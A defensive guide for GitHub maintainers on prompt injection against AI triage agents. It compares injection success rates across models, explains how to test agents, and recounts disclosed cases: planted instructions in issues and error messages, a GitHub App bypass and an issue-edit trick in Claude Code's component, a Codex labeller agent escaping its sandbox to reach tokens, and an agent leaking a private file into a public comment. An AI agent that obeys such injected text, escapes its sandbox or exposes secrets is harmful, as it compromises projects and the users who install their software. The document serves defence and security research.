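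| Model | OpenAI's test, one attempt | Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |

Luna did best in OpenAI's test and worst on Gray Swan's attacks. This may be because training against one attacker protects best against similar attacks, though the tests also used different scenarios. Either way, owners should not choose a model based only on its developer's own score.

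The next model improved on both kinds of test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the success rate of indirect attacks in the company's own test fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. On a larger set of Gray Swan's attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts fell about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. Sol's rate was 27.0% on this set but 20.0% in Anthropic's test, so two selections of attacks from the same source can give noticeably different results.

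Anthropic uses Shade, a commercial automated attacker from Gray Swan. In Anthropic's coding tests, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Filters that inspect outside material before the model acts on it reduced the number of breached scenarios to four. That number matters more than the success rate per attempt to an owner facing rehearsed attacks, because the attacker can discard failed attempts.

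Shade prepared its attacks on earlier models and then transferred them to Opus 5. An attacker who prepared on Opus 5 itself might do better. Anthropic, however, considers its tests easier for attackers than real conditions, because real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up and may be caught if they try repeatedly. Someone rehearsing on a good copy of a public GitHub agent faces neither obstacle.

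#### Why every change needs a new test

Anthropic's figures also show that a result in one setting is a poor guide to results in another. Claude Mythos 5 was about as resistant as Opus 5 in coding, where 0.45% of attempts succeeded. In a test of browser agents without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and 3.7% against Opus 5.

Changing one setting can make an agent easier to attack in some tasks and harder to attack in others. When Anthropic turned on extended reasoning in Claude Opus 4.8, the success rate of attacks fell from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but rose from 17.8% to 31.5% in browsing. An owner who changes the reasoning setting to save money should therefore test the agent again, just as they should after changing the model. Providers can also alter a hosted service without notice, so it makes sense to repeat the tests regularly even if the owner has changed nothing.

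### What a clean result proves

The reasoning that limits what a published score of zero proves also applies to an owner's own tests. If one attack fails in all of 50 independent runs, its true success rate could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence. For n runs without a success, the upper limit is:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When the number of runs is large, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by that number. The last column of the table gives the chance that at least one of ten live attempts succeeds if the true success rate equals the upper limit.

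| Independent runs without a success | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in ten live attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 45% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 18% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

Fifty clean runs may be enough for an agent that can only apply labels, since a successful attack does little damage. If the agent can reach a publishing token, even 300 would leave a considerable risk. At one to two minutes each, 300 live runs take five to ten hours when run one after another.

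The runs also have to be independent. In GitInject's GitHub tests, each attack on each model either worked all five times or never did. If an owner runs ten different texts five times each, the 50 results may contain little more information than ten results would, in which case the upper limit is closer to 26% than to 6%. Isbarov and colleagues allowed for this in their comparison with the simulators by counting each combination once, no matter how often they repeated it.

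Even if one text fails 3,000 times, another that you haven't tested could work every time. If you only have time for 300 runs, it is usually better to divide them among many texts and routes, then repeat those that came close to succeeding.

### Mistakes that spoil a test

Testing from the owner's account is a common mistake. While developing GitInject, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest attacks. One was to put instructions in the error message of a failed test, where an agent that repairs failed builds would read them. The attack worked five times out of five from the repository owner's account. When it came from an outsider's fork, GitHub left out information that the workflow needed, so the job never started. Only people who could already write to the repository could exploit the weakness.

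The opposite error is more dangerous. If a job doesn't start because of a missing secret or a mistyped setting, the test records no harmful action and looks like a success for the defence. Each series should therefore include a harmless task that the agent must complete. It should also include an attack known to work on a deliberately weakened version of the agent, because if that attack fails, something is wrong with the test.

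Automatic scoring can also give misleading results. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model learned to repeat the target phrase many times, which raised its score without revealing anything useful about the defence. Someone should read a sample of the records, including some the scoring program marked as safe.

Owners sometimes add a line to the prompt instead of fixing the underlying weakness. The new line may stop the exact injection that succeeded but leave every variation of it working. Testers can detect this by keeping some attacks secret from the person writing the fix and trying them afterwards. Static analysis of the workflow files can also show whether the path the attack used is still open.

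Finally, testers may leave the test repository public, as Khan did with his mirror of Cline's. GitInject also makes its repositories public. It deletes them after each run, but a public archive like the one that kept the deleted issue in the Cline case could still preserve a tested injection from a repository that existed for only two minutes.

A private repository avoids this, but strangers can't open issues there. The tester has to invite a second account, and a check on who submitted the text may then treat that account as an insider. To find out whether the job starts for a real outsider, the tester can create a separate public copy and use a new account to open an issue that contains no injection.

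## Choosing controls that hold against a rehearsed attack

Even careful tests can't rule out a working injection, and an attacker who has rehearsed may send one on the first try. The safest assumption is therefore that the first injection will succeed. The owner then has to work out what the agent can reach once it follows a stranger's instructions.

The expected damage from one attack is p × D, where p is the chance that the injection works and D is the damage if it does. Rehearsal can raise p, perhaps a hundredfold on a well-defended model, but it can't raise D beyond what the agent's permissions allow. Suppose a project needs 200 hours to recover from a stolen publishing token and one minute to fix a wrong label. With p at 50%, the expected damage is 100 hours of work if the agent can reach the token and 30 seconds if it can only apply labels.

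### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple way to limit D. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes input that its owner can't trust.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data, which includes secrets.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

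A session ends when the agent restarts with an empty context window (the text a model takes into account when it answers). If a task needs all three properties in one session, a person or another reliable check has to approve what the agent does.

Meta's example is an assistant that can read incoming email, search the whole inbox and send replies. A spam message could make it forward private mail to a stranger. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant read email only from trusted senders, denying it access to the real inbox, or having the user check each message before it goes out.

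A public agent has the first property by definition, so its owner has to remove one of the other two or supervise the agent. Meta warns that the rule doesn't cover lesser harms, such as false statements in a reply, and doesn't replace the older principle of least privilege, which is to give each part of a system only the permissions it needs.

The rule is also easy to misapply on GitHub, because it covers one session but a repository runs many jobs. An agent may satisfy the rule but pass its output to another job that holds secrets. Owners should apply the rule to the whole chain of jobs that a stranger's text can influence.

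### A triage agent before and after

Cline's former triage agent had all three properties. It read issues filed by strangers, its runner held a model key and shared a cache with the release job, and the agent could run commands and contact websites. The table compares it with a redesign that only chooses labels.

| Part of the agent | Before | After | What the project loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Any GitHub user | Any GitHub user | Nothing |
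| Shell commands | Allowed | Removed | The agent can't try to reproduce a crash |
| Reading and searching files | Allowed | Removed | It can't point to the code that may be at fault |
| Writing and editing files | Allowed | Removed | It can't draft a fix |
| Fetching pages and searching the web | Allowed | Removed | It can't read a linked log or look for the same fault elsewhere |
| Cache shared with the release job | Yes | No | Some jobs may run more slowly |
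| Output | Whatever its tools allow | Labels from a fixed list, applied by ordinary code | It can't write to the person who reported the fault |

The redesigned job still needs a key to call the model, but a model without tools can't read the key. The model can still suggest duplicates if ordinary code adds recent issue titles to the prompt. A successful injection can now do little more than produce a wrong label.

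That holds only if the code compares each label with the list. In an undated copy of OpenAI's *Issue Labeler*, the workflow for the Codex repository, a script checked the format of the model's answer and then tried to apply whatever label names it found. The list should also leave out any label that starts another job or that maintainers use to signal approval.

### Who may start the agent

A limit on who can start an agent takes effect before the model reads anything, so the quality of the attacker's text doesn't matter. By default, only people with write access can start Anthropic's and OpenAI's components for GitHub. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* advises owners to name any other trusted accounts one by one.

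GitHub (2026) has added workflow execution protections, which are set outside the workflow file. An administrator lists which people, roles and apps may start jobs, and which events may trigger them, for one repository or a whole organisation. GitHub checks these rules before each run, so they still apply if a workflow file contains a mistake. An evaluation mode shows what a rule would block before the administrator enforces it.

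These limits make newcomers wait longer. If only maintainers can start triage, a newcomer's crash report waits until one of them sees it, and the agent saves much less work.

GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a milder option, which limits whose text the agent reads. The filter ranks each item by its author's history with the project and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it. For triage, GitHub Next suggests a level that admits text from regular contributors but hides text written by accounts with no history. A maintainer can admit a hidden issue by adding a label. If a project receives 300 such issues a month and each takes 20 seconds to check, checking them all takes 100 minutes. Because the filter relies on the author's account, it fails when an attacker has hijacked a trusted one.

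#### Two holes in Claude Code's GitHub component

In *Poisoning Claude Code*, RyotaK (2026), a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, showed how a check on who starts the agent can fail. Anthropic's component accepted any GitHub App, a type of automated account, on the assumption that an administrator had installed it. But anyone can register an app and use it to open issues in public repositories. The agent, which had permission to change the project's code, would then process an outsider's text. RyotaK reported this on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later.

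The other problem was in Anthropic's example for issue triage, which many projects copied. It let any GitHub user start the agent. Anthropic's documentation called this setting risky and recommended it only for jobs with very few permissions, such as labelling jobs that can only edit issues.

RyotaK showed that even this permission could be enough for an attack. Someone who stole the labelling job's token could edit an issue that a trusted person had written. A second Claude workflow with much wider permissions would then read the edited issue as trusted text. The workflow's check on who had started it would still pass, because the trusted person had started it.

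Anthropic responded by making the component ignore issues and comments edited after the workflow starts. The component also no longer publishes a summary of each run by default, because an injection could put secrets in it. RyotaK lists several rounds of fixes and new bypasses between February and April. Version 1.0.94 contains the fixes, and Anthropic paid $4,800 in rewards. According to The Hacker News, RyotaK proved the attack only in test repositories, and there is no public sign that anyone used it to alter Anthropic's own component.

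Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a similar failure. A collaborator who could not start Claude could wait for a maintainer to authorise a run and then get later text included in it.

These flaws were all in ordinary code, which developers can fix permanently, unlike a model's tendency to follow instructions. But an attacker can study public code and test attacks on a copy, so a trigger rule should not be the only protection. RyotaK, who has reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system, advises against letting everyone start the agent, even when it has few permissions.

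### Narrow and short-lived credentials

An attacker who controls an agent can use only the credentials that agent can access. Microsoft recommends a separate key for each workflow and environment, with only the permissions the work requires. It also recommends alerts for when someone uses a key from a new address or for an unfamiliar purpose. The main drawback is the extra work, because the owner has more keys to manage and some jobs will fail until their permissions are right.

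Hiding a credential from the agent but leaving it on the runner is less reliable. Anthropic removed credentials from the environment of shell commands, but the main Claude process kept them for its own use. The file-reading tool ran inside that process, so Microsoft's researchers could use it to get the model key. Anthropic closed that route in Claude Code 2.1.128 by blocking access to the sensitive system files, but the key is still in the same process as the tool.

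GitHub Agentic Workflows keep the model key away from the agent. The agent runs in its own container, a closed-off part of the runner, and sends its requests through a proxy in another container that adds the key. An agent that follows an injection therefore has no model key to print. GitHub acknowledges a "fundamental trade-off between security and utility", since coding agents also need compilers, scripts and other files from the machine. It therefore gives the agent read-only access to most of the machine's files and hides selected folders.

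A project can replace its stored publishing token with trusted publishing. The package registry then accepts short-lived proof that a request comes from a particular workflow, so there is no lasting token to steal or forget to revoke, as happened at Cline. GitHub calls removing long-lived credentials from automated jobs the most effective step against this kind of attack.

Trusted publishing has its own weaknesses. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports a flaw in npm's version. Trusted publishing also can't help once an attacker controls the publishing workflow. In August 2026, attackers published ten malicious versions of a programming tool, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). All ten had valid provenance, a signed record of the workflow that built a package,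 but provenance doesn't show whether somebody had tampered with that workflow.

### Separating triage from release

The job that reads strangers' text should share no cache, output, credential or long-lived runner with the job that publishes the software. An injection can then disrupt triage but can't reach the people who install the software. GitHub recommends ordinary workflows for builds and deployments, and agents only for tasks that need interpretation.

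Since June 2026, GitHub has enforced part of this separation. A job that any outsider can trigger, and that runs in the context of the default branch, can now read the shared cache but can't save to it. A new issue can trigger such a job, so this default would have blocked the step from triage to release in the Cline attack. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), an affected job logs a warning and continues without saving, so the owner may need a separate workflow to fill the cache. The owner is still responsible for other connections between jobs, such as a shared token.

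#### The Codex issue labeller

The agent in OpenAI's labeller for the Codex repository could run commands on the runner, even though the labeller seemed to separate its jobs well by giving the agent's job only read access to the repository.

In November 2026, Worty and Madder described in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* a route from a single GitHub issue to the official Codex package, which developers download millions of times a month. They work for the security company Depi. Its scanner had flagged the workflow, but its customers had taken the warning for a false alarm.

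The injection made the agent run commands that escaped the sandbox OpenAI's software puts around them. The agent's environment contained no GitHub tokens, but another process on the same runner had some. One of those tokens gave access to the cache, which a more privileged build job also used. From there, the researchers planned a route to the publishing workflow and its short-lived credentials.

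Worty and Madder write that they gained control over the publishing pipeline, but the evidence is weaker than that, according to the Russian news report *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* (Antipov, 2026). Depi ran the commands and extracted the tokens in its own test environment, and did not demonstrate a malicious release. It also tested the escape in a mode that lets the agent write files, but OpenAI's public workflow used a read-only mode. GitHub's new cache rule may have blocked a later step.

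The difference in modes is hard to judge because the copy of the labeller sets no mode, and OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* listed the writable mode as the default in October 2025. The live workflow may therefore have used different modes at different times. The early part of the attack is well supported, but nobody has shown that the whole chain worked against OpenAI's real configuration.

OpenAI replaced the agent with a single call to a model that has no tools for running commands. The new labeller's security no longer depends on the sandbox, because a rehearsed injection can't make the model run commands. Antipov reports a first reward of $1,000, with the final assessment still open, and no sign that anyone had tampered with the official package.

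### A separate, checked step for writing

An agent that has to do more than choose labels can propose changes for other software to check and carry out. GitHub Agentic Workflows collects the comments, issues and pull requests that the agent proposes while it runs. After the agent stops, ordinary code discards any type of action the owner has not allowed, enforces the owner's limits (for example, at most three pull requests per run), and removes secrets and unwanted links.

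This prevents an injected agent from deleting issues or flooding the project with comments, whatever text the attacker used. However, the agent can't make a change, look at the result and continue in the same run. The control also can't stop harm that comes through an action the owner has allowed.

#### GitLost

Levi's *GitLost*, a July 2026 disclosure, shows that last weakness. The security company Noma tested an agent workflow that read an issue when somebody assigned it and replied with a comment. The workflow could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. An outsider's issue made the agent copy a file from a private repository into a public comment.

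The workflow had all three properties in the Rule of Two. The agent never needed to see a credential, because its tools could already read the private file and it was allowed to post comments. A filter that looks for keys would not stop an ordinary document.

The agent could not read other repositories by default. GitHub says a workflow can do so only if the owner adds a personal access token for them. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* therefore attributes the leak to excessive permissions and a guardrail that an attacker could get past with the right wording. Levi found that wording by trying repeated variations, which an attacker could do on a private copy.

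*GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, by Kiteworks, reports that GitHub updated its documentation but that Noma says the design flaw remains. An owner can avoid the leak by restricting the agent to one public repository. But GitHub Next acknowledges that its system only tracks the movement of private data and does not yet block it from reaching a public place. Until it does, no agent that answers strangers in public should be able to read private repositories.

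### Human approval

A person can stop an attack that every automatic check has missed, if they see what is about to happen and understand it. Human approval is most useful just before an action that is hard to undo, such as a release. Such actions are few, so the reviewer can give each one proper attention.

The approval also has to cover every token that can publish a release. Cline required approval for ordinary releases, but its nightly tokens could publish them without it. In May 2026, npm introduced staged publishing, in which the registry itself holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. If Cline had been able to use this in February, the surviving token alone could not have released the unauthorised version.

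Approving each issue before the agent reads it is weaker, because the maintainer may miss hidden text or a later edit. People also stop reading when they have to approve things all day. Meta says a design that follows its rule can still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning. A maintainer could make the same mistake by merging an agent's pull request after a quick look.

### Prompts and the model's refusals

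Instructions in the prompt take almost no effort to add. Microsoft suggests stating that everything in issues, comments and files is untrusted data, naming the agent's one task and telling it to refuse anything else. These instructions make an agent more predictable and can stop simple attacks, but Microsoft treats them only as an extra layer of defence.

A rehearsed attack has already got past the agent's refusals on a copy of the agent. Randomised prompts make this harder but don't prevent it. Refusals are still worth having because many attackers won't rehearse, but the owner should be able to accept the damage if a refusal fails.

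### What the defaults now cover

GitHub and the vendors changed several defaults in 2026. An owner who set up an agent before then may not have all of them.

| Platform or component | Default or option in late 2026 | What remains for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's shared cache | Read-only for most jobs that outsiders can start | Other links between jobs |
| GitHub's checkout component | Version 7 refuses common unsafe ways of loading an outsider's code | Injections in text, and old versions fixed to an exact commit |
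| Workflow execution protections | Available to all repositories | Writing the rules |
| Claude Code's GitHub component | Only people with write access can start it | Removing a setting that admits everyone |
| Codex's GitHub component | Only people with write access can start it, and Codex runs without administrator rights | The same |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | The agent has no secrets, and software checks its proposed changes | Limiting which repositories it can read |
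| npm staged publishing | Optional | Switching it on |

GitHub (2026) introduced the safer checkout component because jobs that ran unreviewed code from a fork had caused several supply-chain attacks. GitHub also added the protection to older versions, but TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* notes that a workflow fixed to an exact commit or minor version needs a manual update. Execution protections are no longer in preview, and GitHub has added a setting that limits each job's access to the cache.

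These defaults remove several ways for a hijacked agent to reach a release. They do little to protect an owner who has deliberately opened the agent to everyone and given it a shell, because that owner has already overridden the safest default.

### Whether a restricted agent is still useful

Maintainers of open projects can object that these limits remove the reason for having an agent. Their projects depend on strangers, and a newcomer may report a fault that no regular contributor has seen. An agent that ignores newcomers, can't look at the code and can't run anything may save less time than it takes to set up. Meta concedes that some useful agents won't easily fit its rule, such as background processes where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

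The objection is weak for triage, because choosing a label usually requires only the text of the issue. OpenAI has good reason to promote its agent, yet it redesigned its labeller to work without one. An owner can measure the loss by running the labeller with and without an agent on 100 old issues in a private copy, then comparing both sets of labels with the maintainers'.

The objection is stronger for agents that reproduce faults or write fixes, because they have to run code. They can do so on a temporary runner with no secrets beyond a proxied model key, no access to private repositories and no open internet connection. They then propose a change for a maintainer to review. Some tasks will fail without that connection, and reviewing poor proposals can take more time than the agent saves.

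A project can also use two agents. A restricted one labels every issue, and a maintainer starts the more capable one on the few issues that need it. The second agent still needs tight permissions, because an attacker may have written the issue even though a maintainer started the agent.

### One day's work

A maintainer with a single day should begin with the routes that lead to a release.

1. In the first hour, list every workflow that an outsider can start or whose agent reads outsiders' text. Switch off any in which the agent can run commands and the job holds a publishing credential or shares files with a job that does.
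2. Replace every credential that those jobs could reach, now that the old route can't leak the new ones. Confirm that the old credentials no longer work.
3. Spend the next two hours on releases. Switch on staged publishing or another approval that the registry enforces, replace stored tokens with trusted publishing and make sure that the release job loads nothing from triage.
4. In the afternoon, rebuild triage as a model call without tools, and have ordinary code check the labels. If this takes too long, leave the agent off and label issues by hand for a few days.
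5. Update the components that remain. For Claude Code, that means at least version 1.0.94 of the GitHub component and 2.1.128 of the program itself. Look for old versions that a workflow has fixed in place.
6. Use the last hour to run the new workflow on a private copy with a worthless credential planted in it, and to try the new trigger rules in evaluation mode. Rewording the prompt can wait until another day.
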